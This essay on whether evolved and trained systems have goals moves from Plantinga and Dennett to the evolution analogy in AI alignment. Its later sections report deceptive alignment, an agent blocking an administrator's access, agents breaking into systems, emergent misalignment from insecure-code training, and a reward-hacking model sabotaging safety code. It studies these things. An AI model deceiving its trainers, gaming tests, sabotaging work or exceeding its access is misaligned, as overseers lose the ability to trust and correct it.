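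The overall probability of R is its average probability across these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first three have a combined probability of 0.2 and make R 10% likely, while the last has a probability of 0.8 and makes R 90% likely. The probability of R is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Plantinga's first step therefore requires either giving a lot of weight to the unusual possibilities or showing that R is unlikely even in the ordinary one.

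In *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, Plantinga supposes that a belief's content makes no difference to behaviour, so each belief is as likely to be false as true. On that assumption, if a creature had 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters were true would be less than one in 10⁵⁸. The figure is correct, but beliefs are not independent, because the same eyes and brain produce thousands of them and tend to get them right or wrong together.

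Paul's strange beliefs save him from one tiger, but they would usually mislead him elsewhere. If he wants to pet a friendly dog, he will run from it, and if he wants to stroke his baby, he will abandon it. He could avoid these mistakes only if he had a different false belief for each situation that happened to produce the right action. A man who believes that tigers are dangerous and that babies need care needs far fewer beliefs and can use them in new situations.

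Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, add that selection can choose only among variants that exist. Machine guns would have been very effective against lions, but zebras did not evolve them because no zebra ever had one. Likewise, the possibility of a mind like Paul's is not evidence that any of our ancestors had one. Fitelson and Sober also question Plantinga's treatment of beliefs that do not cause behaviour. Malaria resistance and anaemia do not cause each other, but they go together in some populations because the same gene causes both. Beliefs and actions might also go together because they have a common cause in the brain.

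Plantinga has a better example in people who believe that every tree is a witch. They say "that is a witch-tree" where we would say "that is a tree", and they walk around it just as we do, so selection cannot correct their false theory. But they must still be right about where the tree is and how big it is, because selection works against people who keep walking into trees.

For this reason Fitelson and Sober want to divide R by subject. Evolution would lead us to expect reliable beliefs about practical matters that affect survival, and less reliable ones about philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Psychologists have also found that people make systematic errors in reasoning. This uneven record fits evolution well, and it is not obvious why a God who made us in his image as knowers would have produced it. But if we divided R into 100 independent claims about our reliability, and a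 theory gave each a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true would be only about 37%. A low probability for the whole list would therefore not be much of an objection to the theory.

Plantinga suggests that guided evolution is a better theory because it makes reliable minds more likely. Marques Segundo (2023) criticises this suggestion in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*. Fitelson and Sober reply to Plantinga that the same reasoning would let us replace quantum mechanics with the theory that God wills each experimental result, since that theory would make every result certain.

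A naturalist can thus accept Street's argument and reject Plantinga's. False beliefs about tigers tend to get people killed, whereas a false belief about independent moral truths would not, as long as it led to the same behaviour as a true one. But Plantinga also notes that survival gives us little reason to trust highly abstract beliefs, including naturalism. Scientists can use instruments and experiments to catch many of the mistakes that their limited, evolved minds make. Philosophers have fewer such checks, so naturalists and theists alike have reason to be less confident about ultimate questions than about dangers such as tigers.

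## Do trained machines have purposes of their own?

People usually think a machine's purposes belong to whoever made or uses it. In 1987 Daniel Dennett used a story about a robot to argue that human purposes are not so different.

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than four hundred years. A fixed shelter could not move if somebody decided to run a motorway through the site, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It also has to compete or cooperate with robots that protect other sleepers. It may start projects that last a century, and another robot may persuade it to abandon you.

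An original purpose is one that a thing has in its own right rather than one it derives from something else. On the usual view, the robot has only derived purposes, like a thermostat, however cleverly it plans, because you built it to keep you alive. Dennett replied that our purposes would then derive from our genes, as the robot's derive from you, because Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" that preserve their genes. People can act against the spread of their genes, for example by choosing not to have children, but the robot can neglect its sleeper too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed or ignored this comparison, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

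### Can genes give anything a purpose?

The obvious reply is that genes intend nothing, so they cannot give us a purpose as a builder gives one to a robot. John Searle and Jerry Fodor both held that artefacts have only derived meaning and purpose, whereas human minds have the original kind. Fodor relied on this contrast in *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996) when he objected to the idea that Mother Nature has reasons. Dennett agreed that genes cannot reason or represent anything, but argued in *Granny versus mother nature* that meaning can still arise, in small steps, from things that have none.

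That answer explains how our purposes could have arisen, but it does not make us like the robot. If a derived purpose must come from someone who intended it, the robot's purposes are derived and ours are not. If it can come from any process that shaped its owner, both are derived, but calling the robot's purposes derived no longer shows that they are inferior to ours. Under either definition, the robot could also have acquired purposes of its own, as a child conceived to help a sick sibling does.

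Dennett also gave the simpler example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, which for some years had coins struck from the same metal stock as quarters, and the machine accepts those just as readily. Accepting a Panamanian coin is a mistake in the United States, but once a Panamanian company has chosen the machine to detect local coins, the mistake is accepting a quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that the content of human thoughts likewise depends on their history and role, and that in some hard cases no further fact settles what a thought is about.

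Fred Dretske took a position between the two sides. He thought that an artefact could not have original purposes when it left the factory but might acquire them by learning. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point, so we cannot say when a state's meaning becomes fixed. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations. Neither objection shows that learning is irrelevant, and engineers now train many machines instead of writing instructions for everything the machines do.

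### What training does

A neural network is a large set of simple calculations linked by adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest example has one weight and multiplies its input by it. Suppose the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network gives 2, which is 4 too low. A training program calculates that raising the weight would reduce the error and changes it to 1.8, so the answer becomes 3.6. A second adjustment gives 4.56. With these settings, the gap shrinks by two fifths each time, much as the thermostat's gap shrank by half, and the weight approaches 3.

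A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text fluently, though nobody has decided what each weight should do.

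Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares training with natural selection. Selection acts on a population and training on a single system, but in both, features produce effects and feedback from the environment determines which features last. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can give a feature a function, as selection can. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a pattern of weights depends on its part in reducing the error.

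The comparison has limits. The training program calculates which change would help, whereas ordinary mutations arise without regard to need. Training also usually involves no population of rival networks, so it does not satisfy selected-effect theorists who require reproduction. Garson's broader version of the theory, which gives functions to neurons that outlast others because of what they do, fits training better. *Models don't get reward*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a further caution that training does not pick at random from all the networks that would score well. Gradual adjustment is more likely to find a network that would still work fairly well after a small change than one that scores equally well but would then fail badly.

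These differences affect which functions a network's parts have, but need not prevent the parts from having any. If a group of weights has its present values because similar values reduced the error earlier, we can explain the present values by that earlier effect. Some weights will not meet this condition. A weight that made no difference to the error may stay close to its random starting value, and a pattern in the weights may be a by-product of something useful, as the redness of blood is.

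### What the frog's signal represents

Having a goal seems to take more than having a function. A salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream seems to need an inner state that represents the stream, so we need to know whether training can produce such states. Teleosemantics implies that it can, because it holds that a state represents what it had the function of tracking. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) says we should ask why a cat represents birds in the same way that we ask why it has whiskers.

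The standard example is again the frog, which will swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye seems to have misled it, but a signal can be mistaken only if it is supposed to indicate something. According to teleosemantics, this signal is supposed to indicate flies because frogs inherited it for helping their ancestors catch them, so a pellet that triggers it causes an error. On Neander's narrower reading, the signal indicates only something small, dark and moving, so it was accurate and the mistake came later.

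Dennett thought the more generous description was often more informative. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is useful because, before there were buildings, almost the only thing that looked symmetrical in this way was another animal facing the viewer. The cells may therefore let a fish detect that a predator, rival or mate is looking at it. Someone who reported only that the cells detect symmetry would miss why the fish has them. But we cannot determine from the cells' evolutionary history which description gives the one true meaning, and Dennett denied that there always is one.

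### Can a network trained on text represent the world?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models can meet the conditions of teleosemantics because they build internal models that help them predict what comes next. In an experiment published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The board state inside the network therefore helps to explain its success, as teleosemantics requires.

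Most text is less orderly than a list of Othello moves. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that networks are usually pre-trained only to predict missing words, which makes it hard to find a function directed at anything beyond words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière share this doubt about models that have only been pre-trained, but they think later training on people's judgements of the answers may supply the missing functions. They also think a model might gain some temporarily from examples in a user's request.

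Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had expressed the doubt in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal to the fruit.

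Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether an internal map could connect a language model to the real world. Researchers have found that language models respond to the names of similar colours with similar patterns of activity, and that some of their activity follows the order of historical events. Williams warns that such resemblances are easy to find. A network might match the structure of colours only because it matches the way people use colour words. The resemblance supports the claim that the network represents colours only if the network uses it, and if that use explains the network's success at a task that involves colours and not just words.

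This is the problem of the frog again. If true sentences and likely sentences always went together in the training text, training could not have favoured tracking the truth over tracking what people write. Human ratings do not fully separate the two, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Some other kinds of training separate them better, such as when a program rewards a model only if the code it writes runs correctly. Plausible code that fails then gets no reward, so the reward depends on more than how people usually write. A state that helped the model produce working code would then have a function beyond imitating text.

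Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a language model has no intentions to determine what its words mean. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention usually determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she mistakes a cricket bat for the animal, she has said something false, even if everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat. They argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about.

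Their argument depends on the claim that training cannot produce the right kind of inner state, which supporters of teleosemantics deny. Language models respond differently to the word "bat" in a story about caves than in a report on a cricket match, which helps them continue each text. This difference in response may be too simple to count as an intention, but it gives some basis for saying which bat is relevant, so we cannot assume from the start that there is none.

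Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes what a sentence means from whether anything could correct it. A laboratory may report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead after measuring it with a calibrated instrument, while a text-only model may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but only the laboratory could check the sample and discover that the figure was wrong. A model that can run code and read the error messages can similarly find some of its mistakes. The distinction also matters for goals, because a system that cannot detect that it has missed a goal cannot adjust its behavior to reach it.

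### When does training produce a goal?

Butlin holds that the method of training determines whether a system has goals. He compares two networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the training program supplied the correct label after each attempt. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen images and the score. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards for the results of its actions but isn't given correct answers to copy. AlexNet's answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, but DQN's moves change what appears on the screen, and a move that earns nothing now may make a high score possible later.

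DQN's learning method estimates the value of each action by counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. After each action, it calculates

error = R + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts its estimate to remove part of the error. Suppose all estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. In one room of a game, the program can pick up a coin worth 1 point or open a door that earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. The first time it takes the treasure, its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for opening the door rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. Opening the door now has a higher estimated value than taking the coin.

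Butlin argues that DQN opens the door *because* doing so leads to reward later, and that this makes it an agent with a goal. AlexNet's parts have functions, as a heart does, but AlexNet has no goal. A language model that has only been pre-trained also has no goal, because its predictions during training did not affect the text that came next. Companies now also train many language models with reinforcement learning, including on tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. A model trained on such tasks seems to meet Butlin's conditions, since its earlier steps change what it faces later.

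Butlin's view has an awkward consequence. Engineers could record everything DQN does and train a second network to copy it by supplying the correct move each time. The copy might play identically, but on Butlin's account only DQN would have a goal. He accepts this, as he accepts that Davidson's Swampman would not at first be an agent. The training history does explain why the moves are good, which present behaviour does not. But an opponent would have no reason to treat the two players differently, and Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

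### Ends from outside

Even if DQN has a goal, engineers chose the score that it learned to increase. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, classes AI systems with Aristotle's bed. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, as the bed's wood burns, but the end of serving users or increasing a reward comes from design, training and use. Fourie adds that an AI system has several layers, from the chips to the trained model to the service a company sells, and that people may impose conflicting ends on different layers.

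Fourie's account describes where a network's ends came from, but it does not prove that they remain outside the network. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and a young sheepdog with no sheep will try to round up ducks or children. The breeders' purpose explains this tendency, but it is the dog that pursues the ducks. Fourie could answer that a dog is a living thing with ends of its own, and breeders only added to them, whereas a network had none to begin with. The disagreement would then be about what living things have that networks lack.

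One answer is that living things have to keep themselves in existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as a tendency to maintain the organisation that keeps a system viable. For agency, they also require the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A bacterium makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it alive, whereas a language model does not make its chips or pay for its electricity, and it does not decay when nobody uses it. But López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think that the source of a thing's ends alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

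In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) concludes more firmly that a language model has no drive of its own to preserve itself or to dominate anyone. He thinks that all values began with distinctions between what helps an organism to survive and what threatens it. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids a poison that might have killed it, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise weed out through the animal's death. A language model has no life to protect. It learns human values from the text people have written, but Heylighen argues that its goals come from its users' requests.

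This is a good reason not to assume that a language model fears being switched off as an animal fears death, but a weaker reason to deny that the model pursues anything. People on hunger strike pursue aims that endanger their lives, so a purpose does not have to serve survival, even if the capacity for purposes evolved because it aided survival. A user's request also leaves a lot open. A request to make a program run faster, for example, does not specify which files to change or what to do if a test fails. The model has to settle these intermediate aims during the task, and it may settle on some that the user would have forbidden.

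### Measuring goals by prediction

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a mathematical measure of goals that does not depend on where the goals came from. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reports that MacDermott's group defines a decision as goal-directed towards a result to the extent that we can predict the decision well by supposing that it optimises that result. They express the result as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how good it is.

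Their example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese. Suppose that at each junction one path leads towards the cheese and the other leads away. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each path a chance of one half. If the mouse takes the path to the cheese with probability q, where q is at least one half, the hypothesis that it wants cheese improves the prediction by

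1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per junction. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, and one that always heads for the cheese scores 1. A mouse that gets it right 80% of the time scores only about 0.28, because the hypothesis has to allow for frequent exceptions.

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on odd cases. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may behave just like one that is wandering, and every possible way of moving scores 0. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we cannot tell whether the mouse was trying to get there. These examples weaken the definition only a little. Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, they show that some situations give us no evidence about a goal, and researchers can change the situation by putting cheese in the maze.

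The measure is less useful for deciding how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese or anything that relieves hunger, and all three hypotheses predict the same run. An experimenter can separate some of them by offering cream cheese or olives, but finer distinctions will always remain to be tested. Rajcic and Søgaard apply the same point to a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server. The model may be disposed to block access at any time, or only while access would interrupt its task. Both descriptions fit what it did, but they predict different behaviour after the task ends.

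Other agents make the calculation even harder. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the number of cases to calculate grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But once researchers have fixed the maze, the possible actions and the utility function, anyone who does the calculation will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score only measures how well a chosen model fits the system, but they go too far in concluding that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Still, researchers cannot expect a single number to identify the system's real goal.

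A low score can also mean that a system lacks ability rather than a goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2025. They first measured how well language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could do the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan. They then worked out how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used these abilities. Most models fell short of that level, and adding encouragement to the instructions made only a moderate difference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method might avoid some of their odd cases. The tested models date from early 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so the scores may be a poor guide to current systems.

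Researchers can also look for goals inside a network. Xu and Rivera trained a program to recognise, from a network's internal activity, whether its training had rewarded only a few outcomes or many. They treated reward for only a few outcomes as a sign of goal-directedness. This method avoids guessing a utility function from behaviour, but the program can only generalise from the examples its designers chose, so if they were wrong about which networks had goals, its results will be wrong in the same way.

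### What depends on the answer

Investigators already explain what AI agents do by their motives, as the research organisation METR did in August 2026 when it examined agents that had broken into another company's systems. Such an explanation is useful if it correctly predicts what the agents would do in other circumstances, for example if someone removed what they seemed to want. The agents' purposes do not have to be original for the explanation to work. Nor do they have to be original for the agents' behaviour to have serious effects, since the sleeper would die if Dennett's robot left, whether or not the robot had really decided to leave.

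Responsibility also does not pass to a machine just because it has a purpose of its own. Dog owners are responsible for keeping a dangerous dog under control even though the dog has its own reasons for biting. On any of the views above, a company that releases an AI agent can likewise be at fault for harm it should have foreseen.

The philosophical answer matters more when we ask whether anything can be good or bad *for* a machine. If all its purposes are derived, switching it off may frustrate its users but isn't bad for the machine itself. If it has original purposes, we still need to know whether it can feel anything or care what happens to it before we can say whether switching it off wrongs it. A dandelion keeps itself alive, but few people think a gardener wrongs it by pulling it up.

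## What does human evolution show about the goals of trained machines?

Engineers choose the measure that training improves, but the network may come to pursue something else. Many people who worry about this think that it has already happened once, in human evolution. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive fitness, which counts effects on the reproduction of relatives.
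2. Humans nevertheless pursue other things. They use contraception, for example, and sweeten drinks with chemicals that provide almost no energy.
3. Training shapes a network much as natural selection shaped human minds.
4. A machine that people train towards one goal may therefore come to pursue another.

One example can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. Some writers draw the much stronger conclusion that trained machines will almost certainly end up with goals dangerous to people.

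### From sugar to sucralose

In a 2007 series of essays about natural selection, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up an idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They held that animals carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than working out how to reproduce as much as possible. Craving sugar and fat was useful to early humans because both were scarce. We still crave them, although many of us now have more of both than is good for us. In another essay in the series, Yudkowsky argued that humans have many separate desires because natural selection could not produce a mind that understood genes and planned for their spread.

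Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They called the process that adjusts a system the base optimiser. If the system it produces also searches for ways to reach a goal, that system is a mesa-optimiser. In their example from evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser and humans, who may decide not to have children, are mesa-optimisers. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making the system's own goal match the goal of its training. The paper also described deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves well during training because it expects that training would otherwise change its goal.

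Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used the evolutionary example again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As the economist Robin Hanson summarises their reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing that selection or training produced a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new circumstances, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI might act obediently while it is weak and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", which would satisfy the drive behind its obedience without requiring it to obey. They call an AI's eventual preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

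Some of these human tastes may have been easier to predict than the book suggests. In the discussion of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder pointed out that an animal needs to recognise food quickly and can check only a few features, so we should expect it to respond to new things that share those features, as sucralose shares the sweetness of sugar. Lieder thought engineers could predict many of a trained system's errors in the same way. Erich Grunewald replied that this approach would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Lieder's method also requires knowing which features a system responds to, and engineers have no complete list of these for a large network.

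Hanson objects that the book's argument also applies to our descendants. They too will change through selection and learning, so the same reasoning implies that they will kill anyone weaker than themselves. One reply is that our descendants will at least start with brains much like ours and grow up among people. Hanson thinks this matters less than it seems, because culture makes human desires very flexible.

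### Was there a target to miss?

Natural selection has no aims, and in 2023 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, used this to object to the claim that humans have failed to achieve its goal. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not something selection aims at.

He illustrated this with someone who breeds moths for their light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light wings and 80 copies of one for dark wings. All 36 of the lightest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the next generation receives 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. That is 45 new copies for each original light one and 32.5 for each dark one. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder selected for light wings,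 not high fitness. Sotala thinks we should likewise describe natural selection as favouring particular traits.

The favoured traits also change, and sometimes reverse. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals and take over. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that have stopped making it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too and disappears, and making the toxin becomes an advantage again. Sotala contrasted this with training a program to classify pictures, where the criterion stays the same throughout.

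The paper *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports his view of fitness. It compares four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. It adds that we can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Animals live, breed and die whether or not a biologist calculates their fitness, whereas in training the computer calculates the error first and uses it to determine how to change the weights.

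Commenters on Sotala's argument replied that the analogy needs only a consistent pressure, not an aim. If animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection first favours long fur and then short fur. But a tendency to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat would have been useful throughout, and some animals have it. Similarly, the useful traits kept changing, but selection always favoured whichever variants left more copies. Another commenter noted that training can look just as changeable when viewed one step at a time, since each adjustment reduces the error only on the current batch of examples.

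I find this reply persuasive against the first half of Sotala's objection.

A process can favour one effect for thousands of generations and still produce minds that pursue other things, which used to accompany that effect. This can happen whether or not anyone wanted the effect.

Sotala also argued that people still want much of what selection favoured. Most still care about their children, and in a 2022 survey only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. He added that human groups limited their numbers by infanticide long before modern contraception. A commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The commenter also noted that a man today could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, yet hardly anyone tries. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. His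 answer explains the behaviour, but it also concedes the point on which the modest argument depends, because the situations that worry developers are those that training did not include.

Soares had already accepted in 2022 that evolution cannot want anything. He thought this made matters worse, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too confused to count as clear goals. But people can say what they want and object when they don't get it, so an AI would have evidence of their wishes, though it might not care about them.

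### Genes, brains and culture

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that natural selection shaped the genes that build a learning brain, not the connections within it, and that people then acquire their values through experience. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour did not.

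Pope argues that a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are separate learners with different experiences. A person who likes ice cream learned to like it by eating it. The human case is therefore more like training two new copies of a network on different data, which we would expect to produce different results, than like training one AI in one setting and seeing it behave differently in another.

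Pope also explains why human abilities grew so quickly. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. Humans pass some of their learning on through culture, and even if only one ten-thousandth survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, so he expects no similar jump in AI abilities.

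The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the human case must be some evidence. If people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, we would have counted that as evidence that training achieves its goals, so the actual result should count at least slightly against that view. How much it counts depends on how likely the human outcome would be if training tends to miss its goals, and how likely if it does not. If those probabilities were 90% and 80%, the outcome would multiply the odds that training tends to miss its goals by only 1.125. Pope in effect holds that the two probabilities are equal, because learning on two levels explains the human outcome and developers do not train networks that way.

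Mowshowitz also doubted that Pope's account should reassure anyone. If people's values depend on the details of what they learn from, an AI's values may depend on details of its data and training that developers keep changing.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, questioned Pope's account of why human abilities grew so suddenly. Many animals pass on more than genes, since the young imitate their parents and beavers inherit dams. Kulveit suggested that the decisive change may have been culture itself, once ideas could spread from brain to brain and undergo a kind of selection. If nobody knows why human abilities grew so fast, Pope cannot be sure that the cause is missing from AI development. One reader answered that a dam carries far less information than speech. Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's explanation of the growth in abilities but barely affects Pope's point about values, which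 requires only that genes do not specify what each person learns to want.

### How training differs from evolution

Before training starts, developers decide on the task, obtain the data and define a cost function, the measure of error that training reduces (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The table compares these steps with evolution and with what a person learns in a lifetime.

| | Natural selection | Human learning | Training a network |
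|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criterion? | Nobody | Nobody chose our inborn pleasures and pains, but parents and teachers add rewards | Developers |
| What changes? | The frequencies of gene variants | Connections in one brain | The network's weights |
| How often does feedback come? | Through births and deaths over generations | Continually | After each batch of examples |
| Can a trainer inspect and correct the result? | There is no trainer | Parents and teachers can correct behaviour but cannot read the brain's connections | Developers can read every weight, test the network and retrain it, but cannot yet say what most weights do |

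Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, base their criticism of the book on the second row. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training AI systems, so they have a financial interest in the dispute, though this does not make their argument wrong. They point out that selection can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Training can adjust every weight in a network, so they expect developers to get something much closer to what they train for. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, and where the child will very probably come to think so too.

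Finer control does not remove the problem if several motives lead to the same behaviour. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement that does not mention evolution. An AI that learns to paint a barn red may have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks rather than red barns, since any of these motives would get the barn painted. Training could change any of the AI's weights, but if every motive earns the same reward, the reward does not favour any of them. The child in the other example might likewise refuse interest on principle or only to avoid disapproval, and we could not tell which until disapproval was no longer a risk.

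Developers can try to separate such motives by varying the training, which natural selection could not do in advance. Harms agrees that an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt is a real advantage, but he doubts that developers will anticipate enough. Our ancestors evolved without condoms, and an AI may likewise face technologies that nobody has invented yet. He imagines a human mind that has been copied onto a computer and has altered itself to want only accountancy work. Almost nothing in a language model's training would prepare it to decide how to treat such a being.

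### Do human numbers count as success?

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape, measured by how many copies of their genes exist. The species has multiplied even though many individuals avoid having children. If intelligence usually turned animals away from reproduction, we might also expect to find ruins of earlier intelligent species that had stopped breeding, but nobody has found any.

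Commenters objected to using the size of the human population as the score, because it does not measure what selection favoured. Selection favours variants that spread relative to their rivals, even when the population as a whole does worse, as when defectors replace cooperators. One commenter pointed out that such a variant would spread even if it eventually drove the species to extinction.

Cannell replied that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. This fairly answers anyone who cites human evolution as an example of disaster. But if selection has no target, as Sotala argued, it can neither succeed nor fail, however large or small the population is.

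The human record is also short. One commenter put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, though many rich countries are well below that level. Others expected selection to correct low fertility over many generations, as people who want more children leave more descendants. Developers could not rely on such a slow correction if an AI's goals turned out to be dangerous.

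### Evidence from trained systems

Researchers can test trained systems directly instead of relying on a comparison with evolution. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal that training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward measure is correct, unlike reward hacking, in which a system exploits a faulty measure to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

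Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with simple video games. In CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. In a third, the program earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the program kept collecting more than it could use.

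The keys resemble sugar, because both were worth pursuing only while they were scarce. But the mouse was repeating what training had rewarded, so anyone who had looked at the training mazes could have predicted its mistake. The researchers could greatly reduce the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. That remedy is harder to apply to a large language model, because nobody can list everything that always occurs together in its training data.

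In 2025, researchers found that language models can learn something much broader than the task they are trained on. Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. What the model learned therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not just on the code it wrote.

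Later that year the AI company Anthropic reported a similar result with reward hacking. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

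Both experiments support the view that training for one thing can produce another. They are weaker evidence about ordinary products, because the researchers chose conditions likely to reveal the problem. A one-line instruction worked in the second experiment, which suggests that developers can sometimes control how a lesson generalises once they understand it.

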